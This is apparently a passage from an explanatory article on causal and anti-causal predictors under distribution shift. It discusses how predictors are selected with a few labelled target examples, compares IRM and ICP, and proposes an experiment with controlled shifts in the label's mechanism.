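The causal predictor is the most sensitive of the three to a change in the label's mechanism. X₃ and X₄ are effects of Y, so they rise with Y and correct most of the error, like the blood test in the hospital example. A change in the size of a causal effect works the same way. If the effect of X₁ changes by δ and t is zero, s² in these formulas becomes δ² times the average of X₁². The correction from X₃ and X₄ may be one reason anti-causal features improved accuracy in new environments in Nastl and Hardt's comparison.

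A slight shift in the causal relationship does little harm to the causal predictor, whose error rises only from 1 to 1.01 at s = 0.1. The difference between its error and that of the predictor that uses all the variables matters more. Even with no shift, the causal predictor has three times the error, and a shift in the label's mechanism widens this difference when X₃ is stable.

### Choosing with a few labelled examples

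In practice, nobody knows t in advance. The 2026 paper is mainly about how many labelled target examples it takes to choose among predictors trained on the source. Its procedure first discards candidates clearly worse than a model fitted to the target examples alone. It then repeatedly combines the remaining candidates and drops those too far from the combination.

If two candidates differ in error by Δ, and the better one is close to the best possible, roughly 1/Δ target examples are enough to choose correctly, up to constant factors and a minimum sample size. The paper proves that no algorithm can choose reliably with far fewer. In the example with s = 0 and t = 3, the all-feature predictor and the one that uses the causes and X₄ differ in error by 0.83, so a handful of examples could be enough to choose between them. At t = 1 they differ by only 0.056, so choosing correctly takes about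 15 times as many examples, but a wrong choice adds only 0.056 to the error. Knowledge of the causal structure is therefore most useful when the shift is large.

The procedure's guarantee holds even if no candidate is invariant. If the label's mechanism shifts so much that every source predictor is poor, the procedure can use the model fitted to the target examples instead. This makes it more suitable than IRM for someone who suspects that the causal relationship has changed and can obtain some labels.

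In one of the paper's experiments, ICP rejected every set of predictors, which can happen even when violations of invariance are slight. The experiment uses the activity of ten genes in human cells, with one gene as the label. The training data include one unmodified environment and three in which researchers had intervened on the cells. The paper attributes the rejection to the many unobserved variables in the system, but the rejection does not show how large the violations were. The paper's own procedure instead considered all 512 subsets of the other nine genes.

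### The missing measurement

None of these studies measures IRM's accuracy under a controlled shift in the causal relationship. Liu and colleagues measured the size of the shifts but did not include IRM among their 22 methods. Nastl and Hardt included IRM, but on natural environments where they could not control the causal shifts. The 2026 example gives IRM's exact solution, but only for a label whose mechanism is fixed. The house-price and text results of Choraria and colleagues also come from natural data, and nobody knows how far the causal effects drifted between periods.

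An experimenter could fill this gap by taking a real dataset with several environments and changing the labels in one environment by a known amount, based on features whose effect is well established. Training IRM and ERM at each size of change would give a curve like the one from Choe and colleagues, but with realistic features and realistic variation in the spurious relationships.
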